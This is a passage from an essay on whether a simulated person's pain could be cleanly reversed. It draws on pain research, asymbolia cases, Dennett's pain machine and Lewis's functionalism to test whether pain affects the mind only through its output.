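| Before any burn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first burn | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After the second burn | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third burn | 1 | 4 | 7 |

After one burn, only the pan worries her. After three, she is slightly uneasy as soon as she lights the burner.

This kind of learning is compatible with premise 2. The predictions depend on the pain only through the number 8, so if 8 is the output, learning requires nothing from the interior. The operator can also easily reverse the first lesson if they act at once. Doubling the new prediction and subtracting the pain gives the old prediction (2 × 4 − 8 = 0).

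Undoing the first burn takes much more work after the third. The cook now has predictions of 1, 4 and 7. Without the first burn, the other two would have left her with 0, 2 and 6, so the first burn affects every number in the row. To remove its effect by reversal, the operator must undo the third lesson, then the second, then the first, and then teach the second and third again. An operator who has saved the two later 8s can do this without burning her again.

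Human learning is messier than this, because Seymour describes several systems that learn from pain or respond to it, and they need not all use the same signal:

- Innate defences, such as pulling a hand away, begin within a few hundred milliseconds and depend on signals from the earliest stages of the pain pathway.
- Pavlovian learning sets off those defences in advance, when the person meets a cue that has come before pain in the past.
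- Instrumental learning finds actions that avoid pain or bring relief. The brain seems to learn the values of pain and relief separately.
- Cognitive learning builds a model of what happened and uses it to plan. It draws on a slower and more refined signal, which Seymour links to conscious pain.

If he is right, other parts of the mind use information from several stages of pain processing, and no single final number could replace all of it.

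Seymour also argues that conscious pain must influence the cognitive system directly. He thinks that even if it were an epiphenomenon, a by-product of brain activity, people who had felt it would still choose to avoid it in future. This is odd, because philosophers usually define epiphenomena as having no effects, and something with no effects couldn't lead anyone to avoid it. The argument works better as a reason to deny that conscious pain is an epiphenomenon. If it isn't one, the part of a pain that matters most morally is also a part that the cook uses to make plans, and an operator shouldn't expect to find it separate from the rest of her mind.

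Seymour's account is a model, though he cites a good deal of evidence for it from conditioning and brain imaging. He is more tentative about cognitive learning, where the brain's algorithms could be so complex that they are hard to identify.

### Minsky's cascade

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, tied pain to the rest of the mind even more closely. In *From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he uses "pain" only for the sensations that come from an injury, "hurting" for their early effects, and "suffering" for what happens if those effects escalate. In what Minsky calls a cascade, an intense and lasting pain activates some of the mind's resources, which activate others, until the goal of getting rid of the pain has displaced nearly every other goal.

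His example is Joan, who has hurt her knee and has a report to deliver the next day. She tries to work but soon drops her pen. She tries to fetch a pill, but a stab of pain makes her sit down again. Before long she can think only about the knee and the trouble it is causing her.

The cascade is a model that hasn't been confirmed. When Minsky has an imaginary neurologist ask for evidence, he replies that it would be hard to demonstrate until brain scanners could show more. He relies instead on what people complain about when they are suffering, such as missing their goals, being unable to think and becoming a burden to their friends. These complaints fit his model, but they would fit equally well if suffering were a sensation that caused these problems.

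If the model is correct, it is seriously doubtful that pain can be reversed by itself. Another of Minsky's imaginary critics asks why all this machinery couldn't work without making people feel so uncomfortable. Minsky answers that the machinery can't be separated from the discomfort, because feeling uncomfortable is in large part the disruption of one's other thoughts. Much of what is bad about Joan's pain would then lie outside the process an operator would naturally identify as the pain. An operator who returned the signals from her knee to zero, but left her desperate and unable to work, would have removed the pain in Minsky's sense but not the suffering. Reversing the suffering would mean reversing the cascade, which by then includes most of her mind.

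The model explains small pains less well. A paper cut hurts without taking over anyone's mind, and Minsky acknowledges that sometimes a pain is just a pain. So even if he is right about Joan, her cascade may not explain everything bad about pain.

### Distraction

Thinking also affects pain. Jason Buhle and Tor Wager tested both effects in a single experiment in 2010. They adjusted the painful heat and the difficulty of a working-memory task to suit each volunteer. Volunteers reported less pain during the memory task than when they watched a similar display with nothing to remember. They also did worse at the task as the heat increased. Even when the heat stayed the same, they did worse on the trials in which they reported more pain.

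In that last result, performance varied with the pain even though the heat stayed constant, so the heat can't explain the change. But the result doesn't show which way the influence runs. A volunteer might lose track of the task because the pain is worse, or feel more pain because their attention has already wandered. Both could happen within the same few seconds, which makes the two directions of a feedback loop hard to separate.

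Brain and spinal imaging suggests that distraction probably changes more than what people say about their pain. Gligorov (2017), in *Don't Worry, This Will Only Hurt A Bit*, describes an experiment by Irene Tracey and colleagues in which everyone received a stimulus of the same intensity, and distracted participants rated it as less intense. Their scans showed more activity in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can inhibit pain signals, and this activity was associated with the lower ratings.

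In 2012 Christian Sprenger and colleagues looked for the effect in the spinal cord. They scanned volunteers' cords while applying painful heat to the arm and giving them an easy or a hard memory task. During the hard task the volunteers reported less pain, and the part of the cord that receives pain signals from the arm responded less strongly. In a second experiment, naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, reduced the pain relief from distraction by about 40 per cent. Concentrating on a memory task therefore seems to weaken the pain signal before it reaches the brain, partly through opioids.

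Seymour suggests that the brain interferes with pain signals so early because innate defences, which have to be fast, begin near the start of the pain pathway. If someone needs to hold on to a hot object to escape something worse, the brain can't easily cancel the urge to let go without also turning down the pain signal that produces it. On this view, the cook's plans change her pain because they would otherwise conflict with her reflexes.

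### Expectation and placebo

A person's expectations about a treatment can change how much it relieves pain. Shevlin and Friesen (2021), in *Pain, placebo, and cognitive penetration*, describe a study of patients who had just had chest surgery. Some saw a clinician give them a painkiller, while others received it from a hidden machine without knowing when. For all four drugs studied, the hidden dose had to be 50 per cent higher to reduce the pain. Gligorov reports a similar effect in an experiment with the opioid remifentanil, which relieved pain twice as well when people expected it to help and less well when they expected their pain to get worse.

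It is not always clear whether belief in a treatment came before the relief. In one acupuncture study, people who thought they were receiving the real treatment reported more relief than those who thought theirs was a sham. But the first group may have guessed that their treatment was real because their pain was already going away. Shevlin and Friesen acknowledge this problem, and point to other studies in which people who expected to benefit from acupuncture tended to report more relief.

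Patients may also report less pain to please the researchers. But naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can block the relief from a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. If patients were only being polite, naloxone should not change their reports. Shevlin and Friesen also cite experiments in which expecting relief changed activity in the spinal cord. In one of these, as Gligorov explains, Falk Eippert and colleagues found that a placebo reduced the cord's response to painful stimulation.

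Some placebo relief comes from conditioning, as when someone who has often had relief from a white capsule feels better after taking an empty one. People can learn this association without being aware of it. But in experiments, telling people to expect more pain can override the conditioned relief, so beliefs seem to matter too.

### What brain signatures add

Since pain involves many parts of the brain, researchers have looked for patterns of activity that track it. In 2013 Wager and colleagues used machine learning to find one, now called the Neurologic Pain Signature, in brain scans of people receiving heat. They scanned 114 people across four experiments. In the first, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, and from the anticipation or memory of pain, with at least 94 per cent sensitivity and specificity. In a later experiment, the signature response weakened when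 people received the opioid painkiller remifentanil.

This signature mostly follows the incoming signal from the body, which scientists call nociception. In 2017 Choong-Wan Woo, Wager and colleagues found a second pattern that predicted how much pain people reported beyond what the strength of the stimulus explained. It included parts of the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. The pattern helped explain why expectations and a feeling of control changed how much pain people reported.

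Placebos reduce reported pain much more than they reduce the first signature, the Neurologic Pain Signature, which suggests that they don't act mainly by weakening the signal from the body. Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues collected the scans of 603 people from 20 placebo studies. In 2018 they found that placebos had a moderate effect on reported pain (0.66 standard deviations) but a very small one on the signature (0.08). In 2021 they analysed the same people's scans region by region. Placebos slightly reduced activity in many areas that respond to pain, including parts of the insula and thalamus, but the results varied a good deal between studies. In an experiment published in 2024, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues scanned 392 people and found that a placebo clearly reduced reported pain and also reduced the second signature, but had no detectable effect on the first.

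These results do not fit easily with the spinal studies. Distraction and expectation can affect the spinal cord, but in the larger studies most of a placebo's effect seems to arise later, in systems that deal with value and motivation. This makes it hard for an operator to decide what counts as part of a pain. If those later systems help to determine how unpleasant a pain is, they are part of what the operator has to reverse, even though they also have other functions. If they only change what people think about their pain, the operator can leave them alone.

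### Is pain modular?

Philosophers argue about the same boundary under the name of modularity. In the sense that Jerry Fodor made famous in 1983, a mental process is modular if it interprets its inputs using only its own fixed store of information, without access to what the person believes or wants. Philosophers call such a process encapsulated. Many visual illusions seem to involve encapsulated processes, because the illusion persists even after we learn that it is one.

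Casser and Clarke, in *Is pain modular?*, think pain is similar. Their main example is the thermal grill illusion. If you touch alternating warm and cold bars that differ by about 20°C or more, you feel a painful burning, although neither the warm bars nor the cold ones would hurt alone. Knowing that the bars are harmless doesn't seem to stop it. Casser and Clarke say ordinary pains behave the same way. A paper cut still hurts after you look at it and decide it shouldn't hurt so much.

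They consider the possibility that beliefs could affect pain but form too late to do so. They reply that pain is often slow to begin and can start minutes or even days after an injury, which gives the person plenty of time to form an opinion about it. If the opinion still makes no difference, the simplest explanation is that the pain system has no access to it. But they concede that, as far as they know, nobody has systematically studied how beliefs affect the thermal grill illusion, and that they rely on what one researcher in the field told them.

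Shevlin and Friesen think that placebos refute this picture. They look for radical cognitive penetration, in which a belief or desire changes an experience over a short time, without simply redirecting attention, and in a way that fits what the belief or desire is about. Worrying about a deadline until you get a migraine and see bright lights doesn't qualify, because the lights have nothing to do with the deadline. But when a patient feels less pain because she believes she has taken a painkiller, the change fits her belief. Because expectations can affect the spinal cord, Shevlin and Friesen think that at least some placebos change the sensation and not just the patient's opinion of it. Gligorov similarly argues that attention and expectation change how intense a pain feels, and that this is a change in what people perceive. In *Telling the Truth about Pain* she adds that cognition can inhibit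 pain in the somatosensory cortex as well as in the spinal cord.

Casser and Clarke accept that all these influences exist, but they deny that any of them enters the module. Deciding to attend to a toothache is not evidence that the tooth is in a worse state, so attention doesn't give the pain system information about the tooth. It probably selects and strengthens the signals the system receives, much as turning your head changes what your eyes receive without altering how you see.

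Casser and Clarke treat placebos in a similar way. A placebo effect in the spinal cord may occur before the pain system starts interpreting anything, so it changes only the input. A later effect may change only how people judge pain they already feel. In support, they cite an experiment by Katja Wiech and colleagues, which Shevlin and Friesen also cite. The researchers gave volunteers a cue to how likely the next stimulus was to be strong, then asked whether it had been strong or weak. Statistical modelling suggested that the cues mainly affected how the volunteers decided. Shevlin and Friesen take that decision to be an unconscious step in perceiving pain, while Casser and Clarke take it to be a judgement about pain the volunteers already felt.

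These replies are consistent, but they make modularity very hard to test. If every early influence counts as a change of input and every late one as a change of judgement, critics can't look for an influence inside the module until they know where it begins and ends. Casser and Clarke give a partial answer, based on a study suggesting that touch doesn't block the thermal grill illusion in the spinal cord. The interpretation behind the illusion therefore probably happens in the cortex, which is a reason to treat effects in the spinal cord as changes of input. However, this evidence comes from only one unusual kind of pain.

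*Pain: Modularity and Cognitive Constitution* tries to define the boundary of the pain system by its function. On its account, the system gathers information about the body, assesses it in light of the whole situation, and motivates the person to act. Nerve fibres supply some of this information to the spinal cord. The mechanisms that handle beliefs and expectations supply more of it to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region also active during distraction. If the nerve fibres belong to the pain system because of what they supply, it seems arbitrary to leave out the belief mechanisms. But if the belief mechanisms are included, part of the pain system is also part of ordinary thinking, and the system as a whole isn't modular.

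An obvious objection is that the belief mechanisms serve many other purposes. The paper replies that one mechanism can belong to several systems, as when the sense of flavour uses smell and touch. That may be a fair answer about how to classify mechanisms, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reverse a pain, because running a shared mechanism backwards may also undo whatever else it was doing at the time.

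In *Is pain modular?*, Casser and Clarke argued that if the pain system draws inferences from its inputs, it is probably modular. Casser has since changed his mind about that assumption. In *Pain without inference* (2025), he argues that the system doesn't draw inferences, and suggests that pain processing is an unusual form of transduction, the conversion of one kind of signal into another, as when a microphone turns sound into an electrical current. This removes the earlier argument's support for modularity, but it doesn't mean that beliefs can influence pain, since beliefs don't influence a transducer like a microphone either.

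Even if pain were fully modular, premise 2 would not follow, because modularity limits what gets into the pain system, while premise 2 limits only what gets out of the pain. A modular pain system would be closed to what the cook believes about her finger, but her pain could still make her lose count, upset her plans and leave her nervous around the stove. Fodor did suggest that other parts of the mind have little access to a module's intermediate results, which is much closer to premise 2, but Casser and Clarke don't argue for this about pain. Modularity would help the operator more modestly, because running the cook's pain backwards would require a record of only the inputs that her beliefs had already altered, rather than of all her beliefs.

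### What would stop an operator in a human mind

The condition that nothing outside the process has changed it clearly fails in people. A memory task can change a pain while it is happening, even at the level of the spinal cord. The operator would therefore need a log of such influences, and brains have no such log. A simulation could produce one, but it would have to track the cook's attention from moment to moment, and her attention depends partly on how much her finger hurts. Much of the log would therefore record the pain's own effects on her.

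Premise 2 also fails for people if it requires the output to be a single message. Pain interferes with other tasks before it is over, and different learning systems seem to use signals from different stages of it. A defender of the premise can count all of these signals as output, but the experiments don't show where to stop adding signals. It is also unknown whether any side effects would remain outside this wider output, because no experimenter has varied the interior while keeping the output the same.

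The experiments also don't show whether each step of a human pain has an inverse. This may not matter for a simulation, since Bennett's method can make any computing step invertible. But the operator still has to know what the steps are, which is difficult to work out from ratings and scans. Suppose a burn produces a pain signal of 7, and a distracted cook reports a pain of 5. Her distraction may have reduced the signal by 2 before she felt anything, so that she felt only 5. Or she may have felt the full 7 and taken off 2 when she judged how bad it was. She reports 5 either way. A scan of her spinal cord might support the first explanation, but researchers usually average scans over many stimuli, and an average drop of 2 could mean that every pain fell by 2 or that half of them fell by 4 and the rest didn't change. An operator has to reverse one particular pain. If distraction weakened the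 signal, they need a record of that distraction to reverse the pain correctly. If it changed only the cook's judgement, adding 2 to her pain during the reversal would give her a pain of 9, which she never had.

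## Do cases where pain comes apart show that it is separable?

In some patients, part of pain seems to be missing. Some say that a pinprick hurts but don't mind it, and others find something unpleasant but can't say what it feels like. Such cases seem to support premise 2. If brain damage can remove the unpleasant part of a pain and leave the rest, perhaps an operator could run the unpleasant part by itself and then reverse it.

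### Pain asymbolia

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described the best-known of these conditions, pain asymbolia, in 1928. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes Schilder and Stengel's account of a patient who laughed when they pricked her palm, said it hurt, and stretched her hand further towards the examiner.

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients with damage to one side of the brain that included the insula, a fold of cortex deep inside each hemisphere. The researchers pricked and pinched the patients, heated their skin, squeezed their tendons and threatened to slap them. None pulled away or grimaced at the painful stimuli, and some laughed. Three patients also took a test that measured when a stimulus became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, they first found it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared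 with 3.9 for five control subjects. But the gap between painful and intolerable was over 600 per cent greater for the patients.

These thresholds suggest that the patients still noticed pain, although three people is a very small sample. We also can't learn from this study how often asymbolia leaves the sensation intact, because the researchers accepted only patients with no deficit in perceiving pain.

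The indifference often extends well beyond pain. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain 2014) collects examples from the case reports. Patients did not react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives, and most of Berthier's patients did nothing when warned that a painful stimulus was coming. One of Stengel's patients recognised the sound of a lorry's horn but did not get out of the way, and was almost run over.

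### What have these patients lost?

Nikola Grahek brought asymbolia to other philosophers' attention in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007). He took it to be sensation without affect. According to *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, he thought the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion and motivation, normally supplies the affective component. On his account, damage to the back of the insula prevents the brain from combining this with the sensory component, so the patient recognises the pain but has no reason to mind it.

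Grahek's account explains why patients don't wince, but not why they would ignore a lorry's horn. People who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so losing the unpleasantness of pain shouldn't make anyone ignore a horn. Grahek came close to suggesting that the brain damage also disconnects sights and sounds from emotion. Bain replies that this wouldn't explain why patients ignore a spoken warning that they understand and have reason to believe.

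In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain their responses to the lorry, the hammers and the warnings. On Klein's account, as Bain presents it, their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's but no longer moves them to act. Bain borrows a comparison with a burglar alarm to distinguish this view from Grahek's. For Grahek, the system has detected an intruder but the alarm hasn't gone off, whereas for Klein the alarm is ringing and nobody responds.

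Bain objects that if the pain is unpleasant, it is hard to see why patients deny that it is and don't grimace. Someone who didn't care about their body could still want an unpleasant experience to stop, so it is also unclear why they would be content to leave their hand in scalding water.

Bain's own account combines the other two. He thinks a pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to the body as bad, and that damage can seem bad only to someone who cares about their body. If you and I watch a rock fall towards a vase, and only you care about the vase, only you will be afraid for it. On this account, asymbolic patients can feel that something is damaging them, but it doesn't strike them as bad, so the pain isn't unpleasant. One difficulty is that these patients still drink when they are thirsty. Bain suggests that they may have lost their concern about damage but kept their concern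 about the body's needs. That is possible, but he has little independent evidence for the division.

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain at all. Many also had aphasia, which impairs the use or understanding of language, or had trouble understanding speech. Schilder and Stengel pricked one patient's hand and asked a leading question, whether it had hurt. She said it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and that maybe her heart hurt. In a later study of ten patients, five recovered from asymbolia as they recovered from aphasia, and two said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several different conditions.

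Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients have no aphasia, and that brain damage often affects neighbouring functions that have little to do with one another. Patients whose pain has changed so much may also struggle to describe it. Duval and Klein suggest that doctors may have misdiagnosed the patients who never call any experience painful. This may be right, but if a patient has to report pain to count as asymbolic, the fact that asymbolic patients report pain is no longer evidence about the condition.

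Some of the disagreement is about the word "pain". Griffith and Kind argue that if pain essentially consists of a sensation and its unpleasantness, the sensation alone can't be a pain. Duval and Klein answer that pain may be more like a biological species, whose members usually share many features but need not have all of them. For example, someone who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis is still human.

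The substantive disagreements are easier to test, at least in principle:

| Account | What the patient has lost | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Grahek | The unpleasantness of pain | Patients who ignore pain but still jump out of the way of a lorry |
| Klein | Concern for the body | Patients who ignore all bodily threats but say that their pain is unpleasant |
| Bain | Concern for the body, and therefore the unpleasantness of pain | Patients who ignore all bodily threats, find pain neutral, and recover from both together |
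| Griffith and Kind | Different things in different patients | Patients who recover their language and say that they had felt no pain |

The published cases fit Bain's account fairly well, since most of the patients ignored other threats and did not describe their pain as unpleasant. But one of Berthier's patients did react to visual threats, and one of Stengel's patients grimaced. Bain calls his conclusions tentative because the detailed case studies are old and few.

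An operator needs to know which account is right. If Grahek is right, the unpleasantness comes from a separate signal, which the operator could try to find. Klein and Bain both think a person's response to pain depends on a concern for the body that was there before the injury and remains afterwards. This concern is an input to each pain episode rather than part of it, so the operator would need a record of it. Klein's account also raises a moral worry, because patients could be in unpleasant pain while smiling at the examiner. An operator who judged by their behaviour would think the unpleasantness had gone.

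None of these accounts gives an example of Aaronson's case, in which the suffering disappears but outward behaviour stays the same, because people with asymbolia behave very differently from everyone else.

### Lobotomy, cingulotomy and morphine

Surgeons once used lobotomy, which cuts connections in the frontal lobes, to treat severe pain that nothing else relieved. Patients often said afterwards that they still had the pain but no longer minded it. Patients have said similar things after cingulotomy, which destroys a small area in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain.

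Unlike people with asymbolia, people who have had a lobotomy still pull away from pinches and pinpricks, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn’t Painful* notes. Bain therefore suggests that the operation makes them less anxious about their chronic pain without making it less unpleasant. In Minsky's terms, it may stop the cascade that turns pain into suffering. It is hard to be sure, because the patients were severely ill and the surgery also left many of them less concerned about other things.

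Some people who take morphine also say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Duval and Klein note that such reports are apparently common in emergency rooms, but the effect is brief, hard to study ethically, and described by people who are "very, very high on morphine". Opioids probably change the sensation too, since remifentanil weakened the Neurologic Pain Signature. A patient who says that only the unpleasantness has changed may therefore have missed a change in the sensation.

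### Unpleasantness without a clear sensation

Ploner and colleagues (1999) described a patient with the opposite problem. A stroke had damaged the areas on the right side of this 57-year-old man's brain that process sensations from the left side of his body. The researchers heated small spots on the backs of his hands with a laser. He felt ordinary pain in his right hand. When they used stronger pulses on his left hand, he described a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. But he couldn't say what kind of feeling it was, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "pain".

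If this was a case of unpleasantness without sensation, it and asymbolia form a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first ability but keeps the second, and another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists treat a double dissociation as evidence that the brain uses at least partly different processes for the two abilities. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because even if two tasks rely on the same process, brain damage may impair the harder one and spare the easier one.

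Duval and Klein point out that many readers think Ploner's patient simply had a pain he couldn't locate well. He could roughly locate the feeling, which suggests that some of the sensory component had survived. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved during seizures as though they were in pain but reported no pain sensation. These cases separate behaviour from reported sensation, but they don't show that the patients felt something unpleasant, since a seizure could produce the behaviour directly.

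In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues separated the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity in healthy people. Under hypnosis, volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water while the researchers scanned their brains. Suggestions that the water would feel more or less unpleasant changed the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness but not of intensity. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps process the location and strength of a sensation, did not change in the same way.

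The volunteers may have been trying to give the ratings the suggestions called for, but this is less likely to explain the change in the cingulate cortex. The experiment still doesn't show that unpleasantness can occur alone, since the volunteers felt both components throughout. In related experiments published in 1999, Rainville and colleagues found that suggestions about intensity changed the ratings of unpleasantness too. Unpleasantness therefore seems to depend partly on the sensation's intensity. An operator who reversed only the sensory component would have to deal with its earlier effects on the affective one.

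### Dennett's pain machine

Morphine and lobotomy also play a large part in Daniel Dennett's argument about machines and pain. In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), collected in *Brainstorms* (1981), he tries to satisfy a sceptic who thinks that no machine could feel pain. He starts with a program that only describes pain. If the operator types that an anvil has fallen on someone's foot, the program prints that the person hops about and screams. The sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so Dennett adds descriptions of the effects on memory and attention, and then of the pain and its quality. Next he makes the program control a robot that trembles, whimpers and switches on a light labelled "dull throb" at the appropriate times, but the sceptic still wants real pain.

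Dennett then draws a series of flow charts, based on the physiology of the time, to work out what a better design would need. Signals from an injury pass through a gate in the spinal cord, which other nerve signals can partly close. The injury signals then take two paths. The older path goes through the limbic system and makes pain aversive. The newer path goes through the thalamus to the cortex, which identifies where the pain is and what it is like. Both paths affect the parts of the system responsible for beliefs, desires and actions.

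Some arrows in the final chart are a problem for premise 2. One carries "noise" to the reasoning box and represents the kind of interference that the attention experiments measured. Others run from the control centre back to the spinal gate and to the system that interprets incoming signals, which allows for the effects of distraction and expectation. Dennett drew the chart to fit what researchers already believed about pain, so it isn't independent evidence, but it does show how many connections a plausible design would need.

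The chart has no box for pain itself. Dennett considers adding one between the system that interprets the signals and the control centre. If the box only passes signals along, it adds nothing to the chart. If it is supposed to add the awfulness, it is hard to say what should go inside. Dennett imagines two little men in the box, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light comes on. The box would then contain pain, but it would be the little man's pain and not the person's. Dennett suggests that pain is some combination of the elements already on the chart. If so, an operator trying to reverse a pain would need to know which combination it was.

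To answer that question, Dennett thinks, we would have to decide which features are essential to pain, and our ordinary beliefs don't agree. He concentrates on two of them:

1. If you believe that you are in pain, you are in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

It follows that anyone who believes they are in pain is going through something awful. But some patients on morphine seem to believe they are in pain without going through anything awful. Someone who wants to keep both beliefs can say that these patients don't believe what they say. This is consistent, but it means giving up another ordinary belief, that people can usually tell what they believe about their own pain.

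Dennett's argument requires only that the patients believe they are in pain, not that they are right. He can therefore use them as a counterexample even though he says nobody has to accept their reports. His argument is weaker if morphine leaves people too confused to have a clear belief about their pain. He thinks this is unlikely for patients who understood the word "pain" before treatment and show no sign of having forgotten what it means.

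Dennett concludes that no robot could satisfy all our ordinary beliefs about pain, because they are inconsistent, and that human beings couldn't either. Since people obviously do feel pain, he recommends that we give up the idea that it has essential features and that scientists look for the states that normally produce its normal effects. If they find a good theory of those states, someone could in principle build a robot that has them, and Dennett thinks thoughtful people would refrain from kicking it. So he doesn't conclude that a computer can't feel pain, although his title suggests that he does.

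His proposal is compatible with premise 1, but makes it less useful to an operator. A pain may be some computation even if the choice of which steps to call "the pain" is partly a matter of convenience. A scientist can draw the boundary wherever it makes the theory simplest, but an operator who wants to undo a victim's suffering can't, because leaving a step outside the boundary doesn't make it any less unpleasant.

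### From separate damage to separate running

Dennett says that in principle any of the usual causes and effects of pain could occur without the others. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that any of them could work by itself. A car's radio and headlights can each work when the other fails, but neither works without the battery.

A small program can show the same thing about pain. Suppose register s holds the strength of the cook's sensation, u holds its unpleasantness, and a holds her attention, which starts at 10. After a burn of 5, the sensory part of the program sets s to 5 and uses 2 units of attention to locate the injury. The affective part then sets u to 5 and takes half the remaining attention.

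| | s | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burn | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both parts run | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The affective part is missing | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| The sensory part is missing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both parts run, then the operator reverses the sensory part alone | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A psychologist who tested only s and u would find a perfect double dissociation. Without the affective part, the cook feels the burn but doesn't mind it. Without the sensory part, she has an unpleasant feeling that she can't describe. But both parts also change her attention, which neither test measures. If s and u are the parts' specified outputs, the loss of attention is a side effect of removing either part.

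In the last row, the operator relies on the dissociation and gets the wrong result. To reverse the sensory part, the operator clears s and gives back the 2 units of attention. This leaves the cook with 6 units, but she would have had 5 if the sensory part had never run. The affective part took half of the attention that remained after the sensory part ran, so the operator must undo the affective part first, following the usual rule of undoing consequences first. Reversing the affective part alone works because it ran last. Doubling her attention brings it back to 8, the same as if the affective part had been missing.

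Brain damage that removes one component shows what happens when that component doesn't run, but an operator wants to undo a component that has already run, which may be quite different. Dennett describes a possible example in people. Patients who receive morphine before a painful procedure say they feel no pain, while those who receive it after the pain has begun say the pain continues but they don't mind it. He suggests that once pain has begun, the older path has already affected how the brain interprets incoming signals, and blocking this path doesn't quickly undo the effect. His explanation is speculative, but if he is right, the affective component's effect on the sensory one can persist even after a drug has shut the affective component off.

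The cases also don't show whether the remaining component affects the rest of the mind only through an output. Bain notes that painful stimuli still raise the heart rate and cause sweating in people with asymbolia. The signals therefore have effects that a patient who says "that is nothing" isn't reporting. Researchers could look for effects on thinking by applying painful heat while these patients switch between two tasks. If their performance fell as much as other people's does, unpleasantness would not be necessary for that kind of interference. An operator who had removed only the unpleasantness would then still have to undo the interference.

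## Could a process that affects the mind only through its output be a pain?

Brain damage can remove one part of a pain and leave the rest, but none of these patients shows whether the missing part could run alone and still hurt. That depends on what makes a process a pain, which philosophers and neuroscientists dispute. To compare their answers, suppose an engineer rebuilds the simulated cook so that a separate module handles burns. The module processes signals from her finger for five seconds, and its only output is one message to the rest of her mind, "let go, urgency seven." This makes the module output-mediated, so an operator who has kept its inputs could use Bennett's method to clear its interior and keep the message. The question is whether the module contained any pain to clear.

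### Pain as a causal role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the functionalist philosopher David Lewis took an experience to be whatever state occupies a particular causal role. His definition doesn't require pain to produce its usual effects by any particular route. If the module's message upsets the cook, convinces her that she has burned herself and makes her drop the pan, the state that produces the message seems to have the role of pain.

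A message that short probably couldn't do all this. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis adds that part of pain's role is to let people recognise it when it comes again. He thought that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, such as recognising and imagining it, rather than information. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can read everything about it and still lack these abilities. Lewis compares this person to a machine that makes a template of each pattern it is shown but can't make one from a description. The module's message is only a description. A toothache might also have an urgency of seven, so the message wouldn't help the cook recognise a burn next time. To do that, the module would have to output something much closer to the pattern itself, and an operator who kept that output would be keeping more of the pain.

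Lewis's original 1980 essay suggests another way for the module's state to be a pain. He wanted a theory that covered two cases. A madman's pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to avoid it. A Martian hates pain as much as we do, but the state that plays the role of pain in him is the inflation of cavities in his feet. As Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, Lewis defines pain relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain in members of that population. You are in pain if you are in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to you. The madman is in pain because his state usually plays the role of pain in human beings.

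Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* gives a more ordinary example, a man with total paralysis who can be in pain without its usual effects on behaviour. The burn module could be a similar exception. If it contains the state that usually distresses and distracts people, that state is a pain by Lewis's rule, even though an engineer has blocked most of its effects. This is probably the best functionalist case for an isolated pain, although the state would be a pain only because it usually has those effects in other people.

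In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2011) shows how odd Lewis's rule is. He describes a man in whom the usual state of pain plays the role of hunger. By Lewis's rule, the man is in pain. If he killed everyone unlike him, he would become typical of the population and his pain would turn into hunger, although nothing inside him had changed. An operator could get a similar result without killing anyone, by making enough rebuilt cooks that sealed modules became normal. One of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that an extinct population can still be the right one for comparison. Schwitzgebel answered that a person's pain would then depend on distant events that might have left no trace in the brain.

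It is also unclear which population is appropriate for a simulated person. Lewis gave four criteria: the population is human, it includes the individual, the individual is typical of it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward points out that if all four count equally, they produce a tie for a Martian who is also mad. They also produce a tie for the simulated cook.

| Individual | Possible population | Human | Includes the individual | Individual is typical | Natural kind | Total |
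|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madman | Human beings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Madman | Mad human beings | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Human beings | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Simulated cook | Human beings | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Simulated cook | Simulated people | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

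Weighting the criteria differently may not help. Alward argues that being human must outweigh being typical for the theory to handle the madman, but the reverse must hold for it to handle a robot.

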